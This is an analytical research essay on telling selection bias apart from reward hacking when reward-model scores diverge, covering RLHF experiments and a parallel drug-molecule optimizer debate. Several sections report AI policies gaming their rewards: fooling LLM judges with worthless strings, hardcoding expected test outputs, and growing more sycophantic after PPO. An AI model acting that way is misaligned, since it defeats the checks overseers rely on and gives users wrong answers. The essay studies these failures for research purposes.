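λ = [Var(R) + Var(S)] / [Var(R) + Var(S) + Var(e)]

In the example, λ is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. If R and S are correlated, the variance of their sum replaces Var(R) + Var(S). A researcher can estimate λ as the correlation between the two models' scores on reference responses to the same prompt. When all the variables are normally distributed, the expected held-out gain under best-of-n is λ times the training gain, and the selection bias is (1 − λ) times the training gain.

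Predicting the true gain requires a different ratio, Var(R) divided by the total variance, which is 0.5 here. Estimating this ratio requires human judgements or verified outcomes, because true reward and shared error can't be separated using the two reward models' scores alone.

A small gap can therefore mean either that the reward models are accurate or that they share most of their errors. In the next table, the true reward and the total error each have variance 1.0, and only the shared fraction of the error variance changes. In every row, best-of-16 raises the training reward model's score by 2.50 and the true reward by 1.25.

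| Shared variance | Split-specific variance | Reliability | Held-out gain | Visible gap | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 2.37 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 |

The responses are equally good in all four rows. A developer who preferred the smallest gap would choose the last row, where the held-out model detects nothing.

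The relationship between training and held-out scores is a straight line because the distributions are normal. If the errors are larger for some kinds of response than for others, h_x can bend or even turn downward. Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normal but largest for the worst responses, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulated case where best-of-n got worse as n grew, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Estimating h_x from scored reference responses is therefore safer than relying on λ alone.

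### Scores that no reference response reaches

The benchmark requires reference responses with the same training scores as the optimized policy's responses, but strong optimization can push the policy's scores above those of every sampled reference response. In the Gaussian example, the best of 8,192 reference responses scores about 5.4 on average. If reinforcement learning produced a policy with an average training score of 10, fewer than one reference response in a trillion would score that high. The researcher would then have to extrapolate h_x beyond the data.

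The excess gap can depend entirely on how we extrapolate h_x. Suppose the policy that averages 10 on the training model gets 6 from the held-out one. If h_x continues as a straight line with a slope of 0.75, the benchmark is 7.5 and the excess gap is 1.5. If h_x levels off at 5.5, the excess gap is −0.5. The observed scores could be consistent with both extrapolations.

Adding reference samples helps only up to a point. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of responses can change best-of-n's average by at most about nδ times the range of possible rewards. A defect in the top millionth would shift a best-of-1,000 average by no more than a thousandth of the range, too little to notice. In one of their simulations, the errors had slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution, and true reward kept rising up to n = 512, the largest value they tried, although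 in theory it must eventually fall back to the average of an unselected response. They advise never extending a rising curve beyond the size of the sample pool.

KL divergence is a poor substitute for matched scores. Wahi shows that the difference between a learned score and true reward can grow by at most the width of the range of possible errors times the square root of half the KL divergence. Once the divergence reaches 2, this limit is at least the full width of the range, so it no longer constrains the difference. Wahi also constructs two policies where the learned score overstates true reward less for the one further from the reference policy. The further policy, with a divergence of 0.280, had moved away from the response that the learned score overrates, while the nearer one, at 0.013, had moved towards it.

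A more practical approach is to compute the excess gap only for responses that have matches and to report what share of the policy's output they cover. A moderate excess gap is real evidence if 90% of responses have matches, but if only 5% do, the result depends mostly on extrapolation. Saving copies of the policy early in training also helps, because their scores overlap more with the reference policy's.

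### A policy with no excess gap can still be bad

Selection alone can greatly reduce true reward. Wahi gives an example with five possible responses, where the learned score is highest for a rare response with a true reward of only 0.10. The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.31. As n grows, best-of-n raises this average to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. As the KL penalty weakens, the exact KL-penalized optimum's average true reward also rises, to about 0.67, and then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried. Neither policy has an excess gap at any point.

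The same thing happens with real reward models, though not often. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of reward model and task. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. With three of the reward models, best-of-32 selected correct programs less often than random choice, by 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 percentage points. In a separate experiment on 500 mathematics problems, one reward model scored the answers without seeing the questions. The share of selected answers that were correct peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256.

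*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, where very large errors are fairly common. A matched-score test wouldn't detect the damage at the exact optimum, because the reference policy's rare high-scoring responses are just as bad as the optimized policy's.

A policy can also exploit shared error without changing the gap. In the Gaussian example, the average best-of-16 winner has 1.25 of true reward, 0.62 of shared error and 0.62 of split-specific error. Another policy could learn to write long, confident answers that every reward model trained by the recipe overrates. Its responses could have 1.87 of shared error, 0.62 of split-specific error and no more true reward than the reference policy's. Its training gain would still be 2.50 and its held-out gain would still be 1.87, so the gap, the selection bias and the excess gap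 would all be the same as for best-of-16.

The split between selection and exploitation therefore applies to shared error as well, even though two models trained by the same recipe can't show it:

| | Equally high-scoring reference responses have it too | Only the optimized policy has it |
|---|---|---|
| Split-specific error | Selection bias, visible | Excess gap, visible |
| Shared error | Hidden | Hidden |

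### Are selection bias and exploitation different things?

Best-of-n is the hard case because the proof above assigns its whole gap to selection bias, but many researchers describe what it does as exploitation. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that as n grows, best-of-n picks increasingly unusual responses, which the reward model never learned to judge and which score well for superficial reasons. In their experiment on a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and fell to 1.7% at n = 512. Subtracting a penalty for unusual responses from the reward raised accuracy at n = 512 to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and picking the least unusual response gave 22.1%.

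Describing a fall from 17.3% to 1.7% only as a statistical bias leaves out that the selected responses are wrong. A user who receives one doesn't care whether training or selection produced it. Exploitation also doesn't require a policy that has learned anything. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small. On this view, reinforcement learning finds the same flaws that best-of-n would find with an enormous n, and "selection bias" and "exploitation" describe one process at different strengths.

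Selection bias is worth separating from the rest of the gap because a researcher can calculate it for best-of-n from reference responses alone, before anyone optimizes a policy. It appears even when the errors are pure noise. Selection bias can't produce a gap larger than the calculated amount, so any excess means that training changed which responses appear at a given score, and that the held-out model rates the new mix lower. Wahi similarly distinguishes a fixed procedure that favours the high scores of a fixed generator from repeated revision of the generator itself.

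When the errors are well-behaved noise, the policy is fine and only its reported score needs lowering. An excess gap is a reason to change the training, because selecting equally high-scoring responses from the reference policy would have given a better held-out result. Researchers have applied a matched-score test to the same question in programs that design drug molecules.

The argument from astronomically large n is weaker than it looks. Best-of-n preserves the reference policy's mix of responses at each score, however large n is. Training can change that mix, and the excess gap measures the change. The argument is strongest where no reference response scores as high as the trained policy's, because nobody can then observe what the reference policy's mix would have been.

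The distinction helps in interpreting a gap, because a gap no larger than the selection bias is not evidence that training taught the policy to exploit its reward model. It is much less useful for judging harm, since a shortfall caused by selection bias can still be harmful. Yu and colleagues' best-of-512 responses were nearly all wrong, even though there was no excess gap.

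## What gaps have been measured in language models?

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a second reward model on a separate part of their human comparisons, mainly as a cheap substitute for human judges. A few months later, Bai and colleagues (2022) used the split design to test for reward hacking. Others have since measured gaps under best-of-n, replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, or counted specific exploits.

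### Reinforcement learning on half the data

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each half of their comparisons. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes learned from the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. In a second set, each policy learned from a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes scored every policy during training, so each set gave 49 pairings of a policy with a held-out model.

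In every case, the training and held-out scores agreed closely at first and then separated, with the held-out score lower. In the example the paper highlights, the separation began after about 150,000 training samples. The paper concludes that the policy had over-optimized its training reward model, which had become overconfident about the policy's responses.

They did not compare the policies' responses with equally high-scoring responses from the reference policy, so their gap mixes selection bias with any excess gap. The training and held-out curves separated late. If the errors were normally distributed and training only selected high scores, the held-out gain would be a constant fraction of the training gain, and the curves would separate from the start. Perhaps the policies first learned habits that both reward models scored highly and only later found the quirks of one of them, which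 would produce an excess gap.

But the reward models may also have been less reliable at high scores, which would increase the selection bias. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models ranked pairs less accurately when both responses scored highly. Their final reward model ranked 74% of pairs correctly when the responses came mostly from their initial models, but only 67% when the responses came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a shortage of high-scoring examples in the training data. The late separation therefore suggests exploitation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap exploitation caused.

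Bai and colleagues also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. This is supported by the fact that policies trained with small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter held-out model. Their other evidence is weaker. Larger held-out models gave scores that differed more between policies, and they took this as evidence that larger models are better at telling policies apart. But they only subtracted each model's average score without rescaling, so more confident predictions alone could have produced the wider spread.

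The experiment also limited responses to 32 tokens (roughly 25 words), which left little room for a common exploit, writing longer responses. Elsewhere in the project, the limit was 128 tokens.

An earlier stage of the same project shows a failure that splitting the data might miss. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to their data collection. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward models learned what to avoid but not what a sophisticated answer to a difficult request looks like. Reward models trained on either half of such a dataset would learn the same thing, so a held-out one would probably have approved of the therapy advice too. Bai and colleagues called their split experiments inconclusive because of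 this kind of correlated failure.

### A mismatch with human ratings that was partly about the conversations

For a later group of policies, Bai and colleagues compared the reward model's scores with crowdworkers' choices. They converted both to the Elo scale used for chess ratings, where one reward point equals about 174 Elo points. The reward model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

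Some of this apparent reward hacking may come from the two measurements using different conversations. For the reward model's prediction, each policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. The crowdworkers instead held whole conversations in which the two policies being compared wrote all the replies. When the reward model scored the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the mismatch disappeared. Counting only which response the reward model scored higher, and not by how much, made little further difference.

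Adding score differences may also give inaccurate win probabilities. If policy A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 points above C, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 98% chance of beating C. That probability can be too high even if the predictions for both 2-point differences are accurate.

The split design avoids the first problem because both reward models score the same responses to the same prompts. A comparison between reward scores and human ratings also needs to use the same responses and prompts, or a change in the conversations will look like exploitation.

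### Best-of-n gaps measure reliability

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues used the split design with best-of-n in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). They trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used a small language model to generate 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. One reward model chose the best of n responses, and both scored that response.

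They did this for standard reward models and for their own design, the compositional preference model. In this design, a language model rates each response on 13 features, such as readability and factuality, and a simple statistical model learns how to weight each feature. As n grew, the scores of the two standard models diverged more than those of the two compositional models.

Best-of-n has no excess gap, so all of this drift is selection bias. Go and colleagues use the drift to measure how much a reward model depends on its training sample, which is a sound use. The compositional model has only 14 fitted weights, so two samples of 10,000 comparisons should give nearly the same model. But if the language model that rates the features overrates some kind of response, both compositional models will have the same error and the gap won't show it.

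Go and colleagues also tested whether a compositional model picks better responses. They had another language model, Claude, compare each reward model's best-of-16 choice with a random response. On one dataset, Claude preferred the compositional model's choice 74% of the time and the standard model's 59% of the time. On the other, the figures were 58% and 56%, with standard errors of about 4 percentage points.

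Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Dataset Featurization*, using features that a language model had discovered automatically. On HH-RLHF, the dialogue data released by Bai and colleagues, the two reward models' scores separated only at high n. On SHP, a dataset of human-written answers, they separated from about n = 4 onwards. Bravansky and colleagues describe the widening gap as overfitting.

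Differences in reliability could explain this contrast without any exploitation. With normally distributed errors, the gap is (1 − λ) times the training gain, where λ is the reliability. The best of n responses scores about 1.0 standard deviations above average at n = 4 and about 2.8 at n = 256. If λ is 0.9, the gap is 0.1 standard deviations at n = 4 and 0.3 at n = 256, so a noisy plot might show it only at high n. If λ is 0.5, the gap is 0.5 at n = 4 and 1.4 at n = 256.

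The SHP results also show that the reward model with the smallest gap isn't necessarily the best. Among the models built on discovered features, the 5-feature model had the smallest gap. The 50-feature model was the most accurate, ranking 67.9% of test pairs correctly, compared with 61.9% for the 5-feature model. The 14-feature model chose the best responses according to a language model judge, which preferred them to random ones 68.5% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the 5-feature model's choices and 55% for the 50-feature model's.

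The error bars in these plots come from resampling the prompts, so they don't show how much the gap would change if the researchers split the comparisons differently and trained another pair of reward models.

Nakano and colleagues made a rare comparison of a held-out reward model's scores with human judgments. Their language model answered questions using a web browser, and people compared best-of-n answers with ordinary ones. At n = 64, people preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. The held-out reward model predicted people's preferences well over the range of n tested. If the two reward models had shared large errors, the held-out one should have predicted a bigger improvement than people saw, so the result suggests that shared error was small in this case. They limit the finding to policies that had not been optimized against a reward model with reinforcement learning.

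### A gold model in place of people

Gao and colleagues wanted a true reward that they could measure as often as they liked, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to track the policy's true reward.

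Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Setting the gold score to zero for the reference policy, they found that these two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the returns diminish. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The curve returns to zero at d = 5, which requires an n of about 200 billion.

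For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. The formula can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every size of reward model, so only β needed to change.

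They also suggest what the two terms mean. The training score rises roughly in proportion to d, and the gold score would too if β were zero. They interpret the difference between the training score's slope and α as regressional Goodhart, the effect of selecting responses by a noisy score. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, where the policy produces responses unlike any the reward model was trained on.

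For best-of-n, the whole gap is selection bias, including the β term, which measures how bad the highest-scoring reference responses are. β therefore can't be read as the part of the gap due to exploitation. For reinforcement learning, β could contain both selection bias and an excess gap, and the curve doesn't separate them. The estimate of the regressional part is also rough, since Gao and colleagues tried a straight line for the best-of-n training score and found that it fitted badly.

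An earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to separating the two. It compared summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning at the same average training score. People judged their quality to be similar, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from the reference policy in KL divergence. Best-of-n has no excess gap, so reinforcement learning can't have had a large one in that experiment, at least on average. But in a similar comparison, Gao and colleagues found a larger gap for reinforcement learning early in training.

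Gao and colleagues also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap, though the larger one benefited less from optimization. A KL penalty raised the training score at a given divergence without improving the gold score, so it widened the gap. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model's labels always favoured the response it scored higher, whereas human labels contain many mistakes. Reward models trained on human labels therefore probably have more split-specific error, and so more selection bias. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiments can't capture differences between what labellers choose and what people want.

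### What later work confirmed or changed

Go and colleagues ran a separate gold-model experiment with different language models and two datasets. The standard reward model's score again diverged from the gold score as n grew to 256, while the compositional models' scores stayed closer to it. This result is stronger evidence for the compositional models than their smaller split gap, because comparison with a gold model can reveal errors that two reward models share.

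Gao and colleagues also suggested that reward models with the same validation loss (average error on held-out comparisons) would be equally robust to optimization, and they found weak support for this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) casts doubt on this idea for individual models. It compares several reward models of 44 million parameters, each optimized against separately. Under best-of-n, the model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. The earlier result mostly used averages over several training runs, so validation loss may still help predict how robust a typical model will be.

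Many researchers still interpret the gap as Gao and colleagues did. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls a widening gap between the optimized reward and the gold score "a typical signature of reward hacking", but selection bias alone can also widen the gap. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a stricter sign, an outside benchmark score that falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall, but rare, large errors can, so a fall doesn't prove the policy learned an exploit either.

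### The missing three-way experiment

A brief search found no experiment that scored the same policy with its training reward model, a held-out reward model trained on disjoint data, and a gold reward. If all three scores were on one scale, the training gain minus the held-out gain would estimate how much of the policy's gain came from errors specific to the training model's data split. The held-out gain minus the gold gain would estimate how much came from errors the two reward models share.

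The existing experiments only partly compare held-out reward models with a gold model or human judgments. Go and colleagues tested a disjoint-data model and a gold model in separate experiments that used different reward models. Bai and colleagues collected human ratings, but not for the policies in their split experiment. Nakano and colleagues came closest by comparing a held-out model with human preferences on the same best-of-n answers, but they report that the agreement doesn't extend to reinforcement learning.

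With a small change to Gao and colleagues' set-up, a researcher could divide the synthetic labels between two small reward models instead of training one on all of them. The researcher could then optimize a policy against one of the two and score its responses with both and with the gold model. Scoring a pool of reference responses in the same way would also allow a matched-score comparison.

### Counting exploits directly

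Some researchers decide in advance what an exploit looks like and count how often it appears. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Language-model judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening bracket or just the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues listed 14 families of such answers. They counted a response as an exploit if it belonged to one of these families, the judge accepted it, and a separate answer checker, hidden from the trained model, found it wrong.

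Every ten training steps, they measured the share of exploits in two answers to each of 100 problems. They counted a pattern as established once its share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive measurements. Because they measured the rise from the starting level, mistakes the judge was already making don't count as hacking.

The untrained policy almost never produced these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data. At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 33 main runs that started from policies fine-tuned this way, and in none of the three runs without the added patterns. The patterns took hold only on hard problems. The results are therefore better evidence of which loophole a policy will find than of how often exploitation arises naturally.

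The first pattern to take hold could be predicted by multiplying how often the policy produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest product came first in all 12 runs, while the pattern the judge accepted at the highest rate came first in only six.

These numbers also allow a rough matched-score comparison. The judge only accepts or rejects, so pure selection would make accepted responses more common without changing the mix among them. In the main runs, the rarest pattern that took hold initially appeared in about 1.9 accepted responses per training step of 256 responses. The more easily fooled judges initially accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, or 49 to 59 out of 256, so this pattern made up about 3% to 4% of accepted responses. Under pure selection, its share would have stayed near that level even if the policy came to write only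 accepted responses. But it rose by at least 5 percentage points, and Lyu and colleagues describe winning patterns that came to fill most of the policy's output.

The calculation is approximate because it averages over problems, but it suggests that training favoured the exploits over correct answers that earned the same score. This would be an excess gap, measured against the hidden checker. One likely reason is that the same short string works on every problem, while each problem needs a different correct solution.

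*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured three behaviours before and after reinforcement learning with PPO: whether a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees (sycophancy), how long its responses are, and whether it cheats on programming tasks, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs of visible tests. Here are the results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

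| Measure | Before training | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 |
| Average length, in tokens | 142 | 341 |
| Overlap with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 |
| Cheating on programming tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% |
| Solutions that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% |

The model became more useful while also cheating more. A gap would combine these changes into one number, and gold scores could keep rising as cheating became more common.

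Some of these measures are better evidence of exploitation than others. Hardcoding a test's expected output is cheating regardless of its score, although GPT-4 classified the cases and will have made some mistakes. A longer response may contain more information, so length is weaker evidence. Only the increase in sycophancy can come from optimization, since the model gave in about a third of the time before optimization.

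Even a large increase in cheating could come from selection alone, without the policy learning to cheat. Suppose the reference policy cheats on 3.8% of attempts at every task, and cheating always gets the highest reward. A set of 22 attempts would include at least one cheat 57% of the time, so best-of-22 would match the rate after PPO without any training. To distinguish selection from learned exploitation, researchers would need the reward scores of the cheating and honest responses as well as the counts.

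Counts can, however, reveal exploits that several reward models score highly. Beigi and colleagues compared their own defence with an earlier one that looks for responses that reward models score differently. Sycophancy was 47.6% with the earlier defence and 36.4% with theirs, while cheating was 36.4% with the earlier defence and 18.4% with theirs. They attribute the difference to biases that the reward models shared from their training data. They did not test this explanation separately, but if it is right, a held-out reward model trained on similar data would miss much of the same behaviour.

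Counting finds only the exploits that someone thought to look for. If Lyu and colleagues' policy had learned a fifteenth trick, their count would have missed it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* addresses this by having a large language model look for new reward-hacking patterns while the policy trains. In a counselling task, where the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, this process produced 20 penalties. The list of penalties can grow during training, but it covers only patterns that the language model recognizes as exploits.

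## Did molecule optimizers exploit their score, or did the models already disagree?

Chemists have argued over the same question. In computer-aided drug design, a program proposes molecules, a learned model predicts how likely each one is to act on a chosen protein, and the program changes its proposals to raise the prediction. The program corresponds to the policy and the predictor to the training reward model. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) scored the optimized molecules with two further predictors and concluded that the optimizers had exploited the first one. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) replied that the predictors had disagreed before any optimization.

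### Two controls for one score

Renz and colleagues used three datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of laboratory measurements. Each dataset lists molecules as active or inactive against one protein.

| Protein | Molecules | Active molecules | Active molecules in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | 20 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | 70 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | 29 or 30 |

They divided each dataset at random into two halves with the same share of active molecules. The predictors were random forests, collections of decision trees that each vote "active" or "inactive". A molecule's score is the share of trees that vote "active", so it lies between 0 and 1. For each protein they trained three forests:

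- The optimization model learned from one half, and the optimizers tried to raise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the other half.

The seed determines which molecules and chemical features each tree uses. The model control therefore shares any error that comes from the training molecules, such as a chemical group that happens to be common among the active molecules in that half. If a molecule scores high on the optimization model and low on the model control, the difference must come from the random choices in building the forests. The data control can also reveal errors that come from the choice of training molecules. It serves as a held-out reward model, and its gap reflects all of the split-specific error, but neither control reveals error that all three models share.

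Selection alone can produce a gap to the model control of at most about 0.2. With the training half fixed, the 100 trees in a forest vote independently. If a random tree votes "active" with probability p, the score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is at most 0.05. Picking the best of 60,000 equally good molecules would add at most about 4.3 of these standard deviations, according to the earlier table of expected overstatements.

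Renz and colleagues tried three optimizers. The first is a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The second is a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text and trains repeatedly on its own highest-scoring output. The third represents molecules as points in a numerical space and searches that space with a swarm of moving points.

The optimization score rose in all these experiments, while both control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. The optimized molecules were also more similar to the half of the data used to train the optimization model than to the other half. Langevin and colleagues reran the experiments and got nearly the same curves.

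Renz and colleagues reasoned that a feature that really makes a molecule active should raise all three scores. If only one score rises, they argued, the gain must come from a quirk of that model, so the optimization "suffers from model and/or data specific biases". The gap grew during optimization, which seemed to support this. They recommended stopping the optimization once the control scores stop rising, but this requires setting aside a large part of the data for the control, and EGFR had only 40 active molecules.

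### Disagreement before any optimization

The argument assumes that ordinary molecules with high optimization scores also have high control scores. Langevin and colleagues tested this with a version of the matched-score comparison that used molecules from the original datasets instead of reference-policy responses.

1. Set aside 10% of each dataset, which is about 84 molecules for EGFR and DRD2 and 67 for JAK2. Split the rest into halves and train the three forests.
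2. Enlarge the set-aside sample tenfold by swapping chemical groups on the molecules' benzene rings. These variants need no laboratory measurements, because the test only compares the forests' scores.
3. Score the enlarged sample with all three forests. Divide the range of optimization scores into 25 equal bins and record the control scores found in each bin.
4. At each step of an optimization run, take the optimization score of every molecule the run produced and draw 10 control scores from the matching bin.
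5. Find the range that contains 95% of the drawn scores. This is the tolerance interval.
6. Check whether the control scores of the optimized molecules fall below it.

The forests disagreed substantially on the set-aside molecules. The average difference between the optimization score and the data-control score grew with the optimization score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest scorers in all three datasets. On EGFR, the highest-scoring molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimization model and less than 0.2 on the data control. Each of those forests was trained on about 18 active molecules, so disagreement this large is not surprising.

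This means the growing gap no longer supports Renz and colleagues' conclusion. If two models disagree more at higher scores, anything that raises the score, including plain selection, will widen the gap.

The control scores of the optimized molecules never fell below the tolerance intervals. Langevin and colleagues also examined the 5% of set-aside molecules with the highest optimization scores. For EGFR and DRD2, these molecules too resembled the optimization model's training half much more than the other half.

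Random forests would tend to produce this resemblance even without any search. Each tree trains on a random resample that has about a 63% chance of including a given molecule, and a fully grown tree nearly always classifies the molecules it trained on correctly. An active molecule from the training half should therefore score at least about 0.63 on both the optimization model and the model control. Similar molecules may also score highly on both, but this effect would not raise their scores on the data control.

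### What the tolerance intervals could miss

Langevin and colleagues averaged the control scores within each run, plotted the median of the ten run averages, and compared it with a tolerance interval. That interval describes where the scores of single molecules fall. Averages vary much less than single scores, so a score can be far too low for an average and still lie inside the interval.

Suppose set-aside molecules with a certain optimization score have control scores averaging 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so about 95% of the control scores fall between 0.10 and 0.50. An optimizer then produces 100 molecules with the same optimization score and an average control score of 0.15. The optimizer passes the test because 0.15 is inside the interval. But if the 100 molecules are independent and have the same standard deviation, the standard error of their average is 0.01, which puts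 it 15 standard errors below 0.30. Even if the 0.30 average came from only five independent molecules, the difference would still be more than three standard errors.

On EGFR, the test could barely detect exploitation among the highest scorers. The matching set-aside molecules had data-control scores below 0.2, so the interval's lower limit was also below 0.2. A forest's score can't be negative, so scores had little room to fall below the interval.

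A more sensitive test would compare the average control score of the optimized molecules with that of set-aside molecules at the same optimization scores. Its error bars should be calculated with each original molecule and its variants as one group. The tenfold enlargement smooths the curves, but ten variants of one molecule carry much less information than ten unrelated molecules.

The choice of comparison molecules matters too. In the original experiments, the optimizers started from random ChEMBL molecules, not from the dataset used to train the forests. Two forests might disagree either more or less about those unfamiliar molecules. The set-aside sample also has no match for an optimized molecule that scores higher than everything in it.

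The reply is weaker for the model control than for the data control. On set-aside molecules, the difference between the optimization score and the model-control score did not grow with the optimization score, so prior disagreement gives less reason to expect the two scores to diverge during optimization. However, the model-control scores also stayed within their wide intervals.

When presenting the intervals, Langevin and colleagues say only that prior disagreement might fully explain the gap, and that the optimizers may still exploit biases. In the discussion, they make the stronger claim that exploitation is not the explanation. Their evidence supports the cautious version. It shows that Renz and colleagues could not infer exploitation from the gap, but not how much exploitation there was.

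### Models that agreed beforehand

Langevin and colleagues then asked whether optimization would drive apart models that agreed at the start. They built two cases.

For the protein ALDH1, they chose 173 molecules with the same chemical core and matched 128 of them into pairs of similar molecules, 18 pairs active and 46 inactive. They split each pair between two halves of 64 molecules each and set aside the other 45 molecules for testing. For JAK2, they kept the data and changed the forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. In both cases, the three forests largely agreed on the set-aside molecules.

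The same three optimizers then produced no major difference between the optimization and control scores. This is evidence against the idea that a strong optimizer will always find molecules on which two models disagree. But Renz and colleagues' explanation also predicts a small gap here, because an optimizer can't gain much by exploiting one forest if that forest has few quirks that the others lack.

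Another problem with the ALDH1 design is that it puts a near-copy of every molecule in the other half, so the two forests are likely to learn the same mistakes. This turns split-specific error into shared error, which the gap doesn't measure. The JAK2 change is a better test because averaging over more trees and more molecules reduces the noise itself.

According to the article, the optimizers also now started from the set-aside molecules. These come from the same source as the forests' training data, so the optimizers may have stayed closer to familiar chemistry. Either this or the change to the models and data could have removed the gap. However, in the paper's code repository, *IDD papers avoiding failure modes*, the command for the ALDH1 and modified JAK2 experiments specifies a start from ChEMBL, which contradicts the article. The repository also lists a run that keeps the original models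 and changes only the starting population. That run could distinguish between the two explanations, but the article doesn't report the comparison.

Agreement between the forests did not guarantee sensible molecules. On both ALDH1 and JAK2, the text-writing network produced structures that no medicinal chemist would want, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds. Langevin and colleagues conclude that poor chemistry and diverging scores are largely separate problems. The forests were trained to predict activity, not whether a molecule is stable or can be made, so all three can give the same useless structure a high score.

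### Later work on either side

Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, found no consensus in this dispute. Langevin and colleagues had argued that each half of the data was too small and noisy to determine which molecules should score highest. Kajino and colleagues describe them as blaming a mismatch between the two halves, which isn't quite their argument, since random halves come from the same distribution.

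Their own experiment comes close to the three-way comparison that seems to be missing for language models. They treated an existing predictor of activity against the protein CCR5 as the truth. They trained a second predictor on between 64 and 8,192 molecules labelled by the first, and optimized a policy against the second. They then scored the policy's molecules with the first predictor and with a third, trained on 100,000 separate molecules.

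When Kajino and colleagues used 128 training molecules, the third predictor overstated the truth by about twice the difference between the second and third predictors. The overstatement corresponds roughly to shared error, and the difference to the gap. If the same ratio held for the forests, Renz and Langevin were arguing about the smaller part of the problem. But it may not hold, because Kajino and colleagues used neural networks and a different protein.

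They also found that policies trained on different samples were similar. Policies that exploited the quirks of their own predictors should have differed, so this result supports Langevin and colleagues. But each policy could apply only one chemical reaction to its starting molecule, which left little room for exploitation.

*Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations* (Gendreau, Turk and colleagues, 2023) is closer to Renz's view. The team used a neural network to simulate laboratory tests so they could check every optimized molecule against a known answer. Many molecules that met the target according to the predictors failed in the simulator, even when the predictors had excellent accuracy on ordinary molecules. The paper attributes such false positives to hacking, though selection alone would also produce some.

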